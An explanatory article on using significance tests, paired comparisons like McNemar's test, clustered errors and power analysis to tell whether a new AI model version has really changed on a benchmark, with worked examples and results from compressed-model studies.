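# Statistical significance testing for detecting capability changes in AI evaluations

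## What can a significance test say about a change in an AI model?

Statistical significance testing is a set of methods for judging whether a difference in data is larger than chance would ordinarily produce. Researchers in medicine, psychology and agriculture have relied on it since the 1920s. People who evaluate AI systems began using it more recently, to judge whether a difference in scores between a new version of a model and the last one reflects a change in the model or just luck.

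An evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring its answers. A version is one fixed state of a model: a new release, a fine-tuned copy (one trained further on chosen data), a compressed copy that takes less compute to run, or a checkpoint from partway through training. The score an evaluation records only indicates the model's capability, which is what the model can actually do.

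Suppose the old version of a model gets 71 of 100 questions right and the new version gets 74. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that evaluators usually put the higher score in bold in the results table, without necessarily checking whether the lead is larger than the noise.

### Why a score is an estimate

Chance affects a score in two ways, one of which is through the choice of questions. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen super-population of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, calls this super-population the "question universe". Most benchmarks are not really random samples, since their creators write or collect the questions. The assumption is still useful because people care more about the underlying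 skill than about these particular 100 questions, and a different 100 would have given the same model a somewhat different score.

Chance also affects the model's answers. For each input, a generative model samples its output from a probability distribution over possible outputs (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*), so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly another time.

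Miller writes the score on question i as s = x + ε, where x is the average the model would get on that question over endless repeats and ε is the luck of a single run. For an average over n independent questions, the variance (the usual measure of spread) is then

[variance of x across questions + average variance of ε] / n.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the true score (the average over the whole super-population). If each question is marked right or wrong, an evaluator can estimate the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score. For 71 right answers out of 100, that gives 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the three-point gain in the example.

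An evaluator can often remove run-to-run variance by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Miller advises against this because the model may behave differently at that setting, and the noise may just shift into the variance between questions. He gives the example of a true-or-false evaluation in which the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of that chance is 1/12 and the run-to-run variance averages 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero every chance becomes 0 or 1, so the run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4 and the total is unchanged. The evaluator also loses the option of asking each question several times and averaging the answers, which would have reduced the run-to-run variance.

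### Eight passes in ten

The logic of a test is easiest to see on an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose long experience has put a model's pass rate on some kind of task at 5 in 10, and that a new version passes 8 of 10 fresh tasks. (Treating the old rate as known exactly is a simplification; in practice it is an estimate too.)

The test tries to reject the null hypothesis, which here is that the new version's true pass rate is still 0.5. The alternative hypothesis is that the rate has risen. If the null hypothesis is true, each task is like a fair coin toss, and ten tasks have 1,024 equally likely sequences of passes and failures. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight passes, 10 contain nine, and one contains ten. The probability of a result at least as good as the one observed is therefore 56/1,024, or about 0.055.

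That number is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is one-sided because it counts only surprisingly good results. An evaluator who would have been just as interested in a decline should also count the 56 sequences with two passes or fewer, which doubles the p-value to 0.109. The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the data, because picking the side afterwards halves the p-value without adding any evidence.

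To decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, the evaluator compares the p-value with a significance level, which by convention is usually 0.05. A result is called "statistically significant" if its p-value is at or below that level. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that the significance level is part of the study's design and doesn't change with the data, whereas the p-value is a result. With eight passes in ten, the p-value is slightly above 0.05, so the evaluator doesn't reject the null hypothesis at that level.

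Two mistakes are possible. A false alarm (a Type I error, in the textbooks) is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. A missed change (a Type II error) is the failure to reject one that is false. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a change of a stated size is real, so power is one minus the probability of a missed change. With ten tasks the evaluator can choose only among a few rules, and simple binomial arithmetic gives the price of each:

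| Declare an improvement at | False-alarm rate (true rate still 0.5) | Power (true rate now 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more passes | 17.2% | 87.9% |
| 8 or more passes | 5.5% | 67.8% |
| 9 or more passes | 1.1% | 37.6% |
| 10 passes | 0.1% | 10.7% |

To keep false alarms to at most 5%, an evaluator has to require at least nine passes out of ten. This rule misses an increase in the true pass rate from 50% to 80%, an enormous improvement by most standards, about five times in eight.

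A confidence interval gives more information than the test's verdict alone. Greenland and colleagues construct it by testing every possible true rate and keeping those the test does not reject. For eight passes in ten, an exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The "95%" describes the procedure. If the assumptions hold, at least 95% of the intervals it produces over many repeated samples will contain the true rate. Miller recommends a simpler formula for evaluations with many questions, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable for a sample this small. It gives a range from 55% to 105%, which wrongly excludes the old rate of 50% and includes impossible rates above 100%.

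### Graded evidence or a rule for decisions

The founders of significance testing disagreed about how to treat a p-value like the evaluator's 0.055, and their disagreement still shows in how people report results.

R. A. Fisher, the British statistician whose 1925 book *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* made these tests popular, treated the p-value as a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, with smaller values being stronger evidence. He took a significant result to mean that either something rare has happened or the null hypothesis does not explain the data well. Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, notes that p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, have about the same significance for a Fisherian, and 0.055 would be a reason to run more tasks.

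Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked a question Fisher had not, which was why an evaluator should use one test statistic rather than another. Their 1933 answer requires an explicit alternative hypothesis. Among all tests that keep false alarms under a chosen bound, the best is the one that misses the fewest real changes. They looked for rules that would seldom lead to errors in the long run, "without hoping to know whether each separate hypothesis is true or false". With a 5% bound, a p-value of 0.055 therefore leads to the same action as one of 0.5. According to Perezgonzalez, the evaluator can accept the null hypothesis after a result outside the rejection region only if the test had good power, which by convention means at least 80%. The ten-task test had 38%, so the evaluator can't conclude either that the model changed or that it stayed the same.

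Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, points out that Fisher himself spread the 5% convention by printing tables for a few selected levels, and that Pearson later credited those tables with suggesting the idea of controlling false alarms. Neyman and Pearson recommended no standard level and left the investigator to balance the two errors. Although Fisher had helped establish the 5% convention, he later mocked fixed levels as "absurdly academic". He also rejected calculations of power, arguing that nobody can work out the rate of missed changes from the null hypothesis alone. That is true, and it is why the table above had to specify a rate of 0.8 to give a figure for power.

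Current practice mixes the two theories. A typical report fixes a significance level of 0.05 in advance, as Neyman and Pearson would, then presents the exact p-value as a measure of evidence, as Fisher would, and often leaves out power. Perezgonzalez calls this mixture incongruent. Lehmann thinks the two theories complement each other in their main practical aspects, and his view seems more useful for AI evaluation. A developer who runs the same regression test on every weekly build makes the same decision repeatedly, and long-run error rates describe that situation well. A single surprising result on a new evaluation is much closer to the kind of problem Fisher had in mind.

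### The probability that nothing changed

People very often misread a p-value of 0.055 as a 5.5% chance that the model has not changed. In a 1986 survey by Michael Oakes, 70 academic psychologists judged six false statements about a significant result, including that it gives the probability of the null hypothesis. Between 60% and 86% of them endorsed each of three statements. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this survey and 54 others like it, with more than 15,000 participants in all, and found the same confusions in every group. When other researchers reused Oakes's statements, 80% of the methodology instructors they asked got at least one wrong.

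The American Statistical Association went so far as to issue a formal warning. The p-value, as Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, put it on the association's behalf, is a statement about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation, and says nothing about how probable the explanation is. Greenland and colleagues give the reason: the calculation starts by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so its output cannot be the probability of that assumption. Nor is the null hypothesis the only assumption on trial. A p-value can also be small because the questions were not independent, or because someone ran twenty comparisons and reported the best one. (Whether a method that weighs no rival explanation can count as evidence at all is a separate and older dispute.)

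To get from data to the probability of a hypothesis, one needs Bayes' rule. In its odds form, with H1 for "the rate has risen" and H0 for "the rate is still 0.5", it reads:

P(H1 | data) / P(H0 | data) = [P(H1) / P(H0)] × [P(data | H1) / P(data | H0)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, how plausible a rise was before anyone saw the data. The ratio on the left is the posterior odds, how plausible it is afterwards. The remaining factor, which converts the prior odds into the posterior odds, measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other.

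If H1 specifies a single rate, that measure is a likelihood ratio. The probability of exactly eight passes in ten is 0.302 if the true rate is 0.8 and 0.044 if it is 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is about 6.9. No other choice of rate for H1 would give a higher ratio, because 0.8 fits the data best.

The hypothesis that the rate has risen covers many possible rates, though, and a fair comparison has to include the ones that fit the data badly. The Bayes factor does this by averaging the probability of the data over all the rates a hypothesis allows, weighted by their prior plausibility. With equal weight on every rate between 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.176, and the Bayes factor is about 4.

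The probability that nothing changed depends on the prior. If a rise and no rise were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of a rise, and the probability that nothing changed is 20%. If instead the new version was a compressed copy, and only one such copy in ten improves, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 4 to 9, and the probability that nothing changed is 69%. The p-value is 0.055 in both cases, far below either probability.

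The same reasoning yields a credible interval, a range that holds the true value with a stated posterior probability. With equal prior weight on every pass rate from 0 to 1, the 95% credible interval for the new version runs from 48% to 94%. Most people believe a confidence interval means this. When 562 Dutch students and researchers were shown six false readings of a confidence interval, only about 2% recognised all six as false. The Bayesian reading requires a prior, and Lehmann notes that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson were motivated by the wish to avoid priors.

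### Three kinds of change

"Has the model changed?" can mean several things, and each calls for a different null hypothesis.

Evaluators commonly test whether a model's score has changed between two versions. The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same true score. Evaluators usually want to detect both gains and losses, since fine-tuning may improve one skill while weakening another.

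A developer may set a threshold in advance, for instance by promising extra safeguards for any version that can complete a certain dangerous task more than half the time. Testing whether a version has crossed that threshold means comparing its pass rate with a fixed value, not with the previous version's score. A model can improve a great deal and stay below the threshold, or cross it with a gain too small to detect. The null hypothesis in such a test is one-sided, meaning that it places the pass rate on one side of the threshold, and the choice of side matters a lot. Suppose the same ten tasks now test a dangerous skill. If the null hypothesis is that the pass rate is at most 50%, the p-value is 0.055, so under a strict 0.05 rule the model has not been shown to exceed the threshold. If the null hypothesis is instead that the pass rate is at least 50%, so that the model counts as dangerous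 until the data show otherwise, the p-value is 0.989, and the data provide no evidence that the model is below the threshold.

The remaining case is what researchers call an emergent capability, where models fail at a task through several sizes or stages of training and then succeed within one step. Comparing two versions is not enough to show that an ability appeared abruptly. If one checkpoint passes 1 task in 10 and the next passes 8 in 10, a test may well reject the hypothesis that they are equal, but a steep, gradual climb between the two would produce the same scores. The null hypothesis has to be that the ability grew smoothly, and testing it takes a series of versions close enough together to show the shape of the curve.

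## How do you test whether two versions differ on the same benchmark?

Suppose a developer gives two versions of a model the same 500 questions. The old version gets 320 right (64%) and the new one gets 340 right (68%). This invented table sorts the questions by which version answered them correctly:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 290 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 130 |

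An evaluator who knows only the two percentages has to treat them as independent samples, as if the two versions had answered different questions. The standard errors are then 2.15 points for the old score and 2.09 for the new one. In the unpaired formula that Miller gives, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.99 points. The four-point gain is z = 4/2.99 = 1.34 standard errors from zero. The two-sided p-value is about 0.18, so most evaluators would attribute the gain to noise.

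### Using the fact that the questions are the same

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar worked out how to compare two percentages that come from the same cases. The 290 questions that both versions got right and the 130 that both got wrong affect the two scores equally, so they don't help show which version is better. The comparison therefore depends on the other 80 questions, called discordant questions or flips, which only one version answered correctly.

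If both versions have the same true score, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 80 flips behave like 80 tosses of a fair coin. The evaluator would expect about 40 of each but observes 50 gains and 30 losses. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400/80 = 5.0

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared z. The p-value is about 0.025. An evaluator can also skip the approximation and calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as with the eight passes in ten. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 is 0.033. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) gives a version of the statistic that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for approximating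 whole counts with a smooth curve. This version gives 4.51 and a p-value of 0.034, close to the exact 0.033.

On the same 500 questions, the unpaired formula gives 0.18 and the paired formula gives about 0.03. The smaller figure is the right one, because the unpaired formula includes a source of error that barely affects this comparison. Another draw of 500 questions might have contained more hard ones, which would have lowered both scores and left the gap between them nearly unchanged. The unpaired formula counts that risk twice, once for each score.

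Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of a version on a question as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the version + effect of the question + leftover noise

If you subtract the old version's score from the new version's on the same question, the overall average and the effect of the question cancel, leaving only the difference between the versions and some noise.

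In the table, the variance of a single mark is 0.230 for the old version and 0.218 for the new one, which add up to 0.448. The covariance, which measures how much the two versions tend to succeed on the same questions, is 0.58 − 0.64 × 0.68 = 0.145. With pairing, the covariance is subtracted twice, so the variance of the difference between the two marks is 0.158. This reduces the standard error of the gain from 2.99 points to 1.78, and the 95% confidence interval narrows from between −1.9 and 9.9 points to between 0.5 and 7.5. To get the same precision with separate questions for each version, the developer would need about 1,400 questions per version.

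The saving depends on how often the versions agree. All three of these results are compatible with scores of 64% and 68%:

| Right only for the old version | Right only for the new version | McNemar's statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 13.3 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.025 |
| 102 | 122 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The last row shows roughly what to expect if the two versions succeeded independently of each other, in which case pairing gains nothing. Mandujano Reyes found a modest benefit, between those extremes, when he compared six open models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 differences between models were significant with or without it. His models came from three developers and agreed much less often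 than two versions of one model usually do.

Outsiders can't run a paired test from two published percentages. They need both versions' results on each question, which they seldom get. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with per-question results for the tasks the claim relied on.

### Questions that share a passage

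Counting flips like coin tosses assumes they are independent. When several questions in a reading-comprehension benchmark concern one passage, a version that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Translations of one question into several languages create the same problem.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats the passage as the unit that chance selects. The evaluator takes the difference between the versions on each question, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each passage. Then:

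standard error = √(sum of the squared passage totals) / number of questions

If the changes within a passage are uncorrelated, this standard error is about the same as the ordinary paired one. If they are perfectly correlated, each passage counts as a single observation, however many questions it has.

Suppose the 500 questions cover 100 passages, with five questions each, and score changes on questions about the same passage have a correlation of only 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The standard error rises from 1.78 points to 2.11, z falls to 1.90, and the p-value rises to 0.06, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

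On evaluations of Anthropic models, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1 times the naive ones on the reading benchmark RACE-H, 1.9 times on a set of mathematics problems in several languages, and three times on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. These ratios apply to a single model's score. The correction for a difference between versions should usually be smaller, because subtracting the scores cancels the difficulty of a passage, just as it cancels the difficulty of a question. Results on a passage's questions may still improve or worsen together, and an evaluator has to measure that tendency in their own data.

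Another way is to resample the passages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, repeatedly draws whole passages at random, with replacement, and records how much the result varies between draws. Both approaches need many passages. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that clustered standard errors can fail on small benchmarks because they rely on the central limit theorem, which is reliable only with many independent observations.

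Repeated answers to one question are a cluster too. Suppose the developer reruns both versions at temperature zero, gets identical answers, and enters both runs into McNemar's test as 1,000 questions. The flips become 100 gains and 60 losses, the statistic doubles to 10, and the p-value falls to 0.0016, although the second run added no information. The evaluator should first average each version's scores on each question, then compare the averages.

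### Scores other than right and wrong

Once the answers to a question are averaged, its score can be anything between 0 and 1. The same goes for programming tasks scored by the share of tests a program passes, or summaries scored by their overlap with a reference text. McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to such scores. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error, works well when there are many questions. With fewer, an evaluator can use a permutation test.

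A permutation test relies on the fact that if two versions are equally good, it shouldn't matter which of their scores on a question is labeled "old" and which "new". *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes swapping the labels at random on each question, recomputing the overall difference, and repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one.

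Five programming tasks are few enough to do this by hand. Suppose the new version's score minus the old version's is +0.6, +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, a total of +1.4. Swapping the labels on a task reverses the sign of its difference, so five tasks allow 32 combinations of signs. Only two of them total 1.4 or more (the observed one and the one with all five positive), so the one-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. An evaluator who only counted wins and losses, four to one, would get 6/32, or 0.19, because counting leaves out how much larger the wins were than the loss.

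When answers are marked right or wrong, randomly reversing the signs of 80 flips (questions that only one version answered correctly) is equivalent to tossing 80 fair coins, so the permutation test gives the same result as the exact version of McNemar's test. If the questions are clustered by passage, the evaluator should swap the version labels for all the questions about a passage together.

### Looking for damage in compressed models

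Researchers have tested these methods thoroughly on compressed models, which store their numbers at lower precision than the originals. Developers often say these models lose little or nothing. To check such claims, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted McNemar's test in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, a paper from Amazon. In their example, a model scores 50%, and its compressed copy changes from right to wrong or wrong to right on 10% of the questions. Ignoring the pairing would then overstate the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, enough to hide a real drop in accuracy.

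Their exact, one-sided test counts how many flips are losses and calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce at least that many. Because it is one-sided, the test is more sensitive to declines but cannot detect improvements. On the 500-question table, where the new version gained, the p-value would be 0.99.

Developers usually run several benchmarks and want a single overall result. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine them. The pooled test adds up all the losses and gains as if they came from one benchmark, and works best when the decline is spread evenly across benchmarks. The max-drop test finds the benchmark where losses most exceed gains, relative to its number of flips, and compares that excess with the largest that chance would produce among the same number of benchmarks. It works best when only one skill has declined. Fisher's method combines the separate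 p-values by summing their logarithms, and does reasonably well in both cases. Kübler and colleagues flag a copy if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In principle, this rule allows false alarms up to 15% of the time, although their simulations gave a lower rate.

They ran the tests on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions, starting with changes that should not make Llama 3.1 8B worse. They repeated the run unchanged, switched to different software, used one graphics processor instead of eight, and moved to another type of processor. Each time, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change an answer. In the unchanged rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on one benchmark of hard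 mathematics problems, where 162 answers went from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right. The tests flagged none of the four changes.

They then tested compressed copies of three models:

| Model and form of compression | Change in score (points) | Questions flipped | p, pooled | p, max drop | p, Fisher | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | yes |
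| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8-dynamic | −0.05 | 7.6% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.02 | 7.5% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.27 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit weights | −39.46 | 53.1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | yes |
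| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.61 | 4.2% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FP8-dynamic | −0.20 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 0.11 | 0.061 | no |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 | yes |
| Mistral Small 3.1, FP8-dynamic | −0.09 | 6.8% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.62 | no |

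Weights are the numbers a model learns, activations are the values it computes as it runs, the cache stores some of those values for reuse, and FP8 is an 8-bit number format. The tests also flagged a copy of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B that had lost 2.6 points after developers removed some of its weights. A software bug seems to have caused the collapse of the 70B model with 4-bit weights, since the drop was much less severe when the researchers spot-checked that copy in different software.

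Fixed rules of thumb do worse on these data. A rule that ignores drops of up to two points would have passed the 8B model with the 8-bit cache, which missed 1,241 questions that the original got right and got right 1,042 that the original missed. A rule that rejects any copy with 5% or more flips would have ruled out the FP8 copy, which scored slightly higher than the original.

Two of the flags are less secure than the others. The first is for the 0.3-point drop on the 70B model, the smallest drop that the abstract claims the tests can "confidently" attribute to real damage. It rests on 20,282 questions because an answer-parsing fault had spoiled one benchmark. The copy lost 453 questions and gained 395, which gives a pooled p-value of 0.025. But the p-value from Fisher's method was above 0.05, and this was one of 13 lossy copies, so "confidently" seems too strong. The second is for the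 8B model with 8-bit weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where it lost 17 and gained four. On the other 24,090 questions, it lost 560 and gained 545. This could be narrow damage or a false alarm, and testing on new science questions would be the way to find out.

Since questions on which the versions agree have no effect on McNemar's test, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original 8B model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro with a little randomness added, and found 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time. Removing these cut the benchmark nearly in half while keeping 86% of the flips for the copy with 4-bit weights and 89% for the one with the 8-bit cache. This suits a developer who has many similar copies to check. However, a copy may fail on questions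 the original always got right, and the shortened benchmark no longer includes them.

### Gains and losses that cancel

The FP8 copy of the 8B model missed 1,095 questions that the original got right, and got 1,106 right that the original missed. Its average score barely changed, but more than six times as many questions flipped as in the plain rerun. The model had changed in a way that a test for lower scores could not detect.

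Two versions of a model often get similar scores while answering different questions correctly. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records, and found that the typical share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in score. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

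Some items flip between versions by chance, because the same model can answer differently from one run to the next. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 caught the flaw in nine of 18 flawed items the first time and eight the second. Its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

To separate luck from change, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. He put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each version ten times and calculated, for each question:

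index = (share right for the new version − share right for the old version) / standard error of the difference

An index beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, the standard error was 0.085, so a question's score had to change by at least two answers in ten to qualify.

The average score rose by 1.6 points, from 37.0% to 38.6%. Cacioli set aside 1,048 questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. He reports that scores reliably improved on 34% of the 952 questions he could analyze and reliably worsened on 28%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, scores reliably improved on 47% and reliably worsened on 39%, while the average rose by 2.8 points.

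The Llama percentages are probably too high. They amount to 591 changed questions, but elsewhere the paper reports 426 (220 improved and 206 worsened). When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, the 95th percentile was 229 changes in each direction, and only the counts implied by the percentages exceed it. The shuffling is also a weak check, because swapping labels reverses a change without removing it.

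The index applies the same standard error to every question. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and each answers it ten times, their numbers of correct answers will differ by two or more about half the time by luck, and the index will classify each of those differences as reliable. Cacioli acknowledges that using a single standard error is a simplification, but reports that estimating it separately by difficulty flags even more change. He suggests that a hierarchical Bayesian model would be better.

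Still, chance can't explain all of the changes. Among the 426 Llama questions that changed, the median change was five answers in ten. A change that large happens by chance at most about 4% of the time, so chance would account for at most about 40 of the 952 questions, but at least 200 changed that much. The changes also differed by subject. For Llama 3.1, more questions improved than worsened in economics, law and psychology, but more worsened than improved in physics. For Qwen 3, more worsened than improved in law.

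A test on the average misses such patterns because its null hypothesis is only that gains and losses balance. Extra flips in both directions make a significant result less likely, since they add noise without adding to the difference. That is why the p-values in the three-row table above rose from 0.0003 to 0.18 as the number of flips grew from 30 to 224.

The 500-question table could hide a reversal of this kind. Suppose half of the questions are mathematics and half are law. In mathematics the new version loses 25 questions and gains five, and in law it loses five and gains 45. The totals are still 30 losses and 50 gains, with a p-value of 0.025, so the new version looks better overall. But its mathematics score has dropped by eight percentage points, with a p-value of 0.0003. An evaluator can detect the drop by testing each subject separately, provided the subjects were chosen before anyone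 saw the results and the significance level is adjusted for the number of tests.

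## How many questions does it take to detect a change?

The four-point gain on the 500 questions was significant, with an exact p-value of 0.033, but the developer was somewhat lucky to detect it. If the true gain is four points and 16% of the questions flip, as in the table, the test will be significant on only about 61% of fresh sets of 500 questions. The developer can calculate this with a power analysis before running the evaluation, when there is still time to add questions.

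### The sample-size formula

Each question gets a mark of +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average mark is the change in score, δ. The discordance rate, d, is the share of questions that flip. A squared mark is 1 if the question flipped and 0 otherwise, so the squares average d and the variance of the marks is d − δ². Over n questions, the standard error of the change is √((d − δ²)/n).

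To hold false alarms to 5%, the two-sided test requires an observed change at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of exactly that size would pass only half the time, since luck pushes the observed change down as often as up. To pass 80% of the time, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

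If 16% of questions flip, detecting a two-point change takes 7.85 × 0.1596 / 0.0004, or about 3,100 questions. If the two versions answered separate questions at around 65% accuracy, the variance would be 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455, and each version would need about 8,900 questions.

| Questions that flip | 1-point change | 2-point change | 4-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6,300 | 1,600 | 380 |
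| 16% | 12,600 | 3,100 | 780 |
| 32% | 25,100 | 6,300 | 1,600 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions, while halving the rate of flips halves the number needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from the top ten models on a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Two neighboring models 1.7 points apart succeeded on nearly the same questions, and it would take 778 questions to tell them apart. Another two neighbors were 1.9 points apart but agreed much less, so they would need 5,786.

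Usually the benchmark already exists, so n is fixed. The formula then gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change the test would detect with 80% power. This is roughly 2.80 × √(d/n), or 5.0 points for 500 questions and 16% flips.

The developer has to guess d in advance, and the best guide is an earlier pair of similar versions. Without one, the developer can use a rule of thumb from a study of more than 100,000 pairs of models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on most benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is the score. At 65% accuracy that is 0.23, so detecting a two-point change would take about 4,500 questions. Answers flip much less often between a model and a lightly compressed copy, so comparing those takes fewer questions.

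Two mistakes make the estimated number of questions too small. The first is to take the sample size for unpaired data that several standard calculators return and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models, which gives half the right number. In Kotawala's example, with scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. The second mistake is to ignore clusters. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1 within passages, as in the earlier example, the number of questions needed rises from 3,100 to about 4,400.

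### What repeated answers can fix

Like the variance of a single score, the variance in the formula has one part from the choice of questions and one from the luck of each answer. Miller shows what repeats do to each part. If each version answers every question K times and the evaluator averages the results, the variance d − δ² becomes

ω² + σ²(old)/K + σ²(new)/K

Here ω² measures how much the true gain varies from question to question, and each σ² is the average variance of one version's answers to the same question. Repeats shrink the last two terms but not ω², because the developer can't learn how the versions would do on a different 500 questions by asking the same 500 again.

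In Miller's example, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would only lower it to about 6.6. (Miller's illustrations contain a slip. He sets ω² to 1/9 for versions whose true scores have a correlation of 0.5, but his own formula gives 1/12. His estimate that a three-point change takes 969 questions, when answers have no luck in them, should be about 730 on his assumptions. The formulas themselves are fine.)

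Repeats help more when more of the noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. On the 500-question benchmark, the total variance is about 0.16. If three quarters of that comes from the answers, ten repeats lower the minimum detectable effect from 5.0 points to 2.9, and further repeats cannot lower it below 2.5. If only a quarter does, ten repeats lower it to 4.4. A developer can estimate the share by running one version twice, since any questions that flip between right and wrong do so only because the answers vary. If 12% of the questions flip on a rerun and 16% flip between versions, and the versions are about equally erratic, the answers account for roughly three quarters of the variance.

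If new questions are as easy to get as repeated answers, asking new questions is better than repeating old ones. Suppose each version gives 2,000 answers, and three quarters of the variance comes from differences between a model's answers to the same question. Asking 500 questions four times each then gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.3 points, while asking 2,000 questions once gives 2.5. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) also finds that, when coding tasks are rewritten in many equivalent ways and the number of runs is fixed, running each rewrite once gives the lowest variance. Developers repeat questions because good new ones are scarce.

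### How noisy current benchmarks are

Miller recommended repeats but didn't measure how much they help in practice. Wang did, and found that the noise from answers is usually larger than the noise from questions when models run at ordinary temperatures. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing reduces this to eight points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between two and four.

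The gain can be larger when the two versions started from the same checkpoint. Wang compared two such training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for a model to fix. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per issue, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

Wang's data also show the shift in noise that Miller warned could result from lowering the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the main source of noise was variation among answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8 and differences between questions at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

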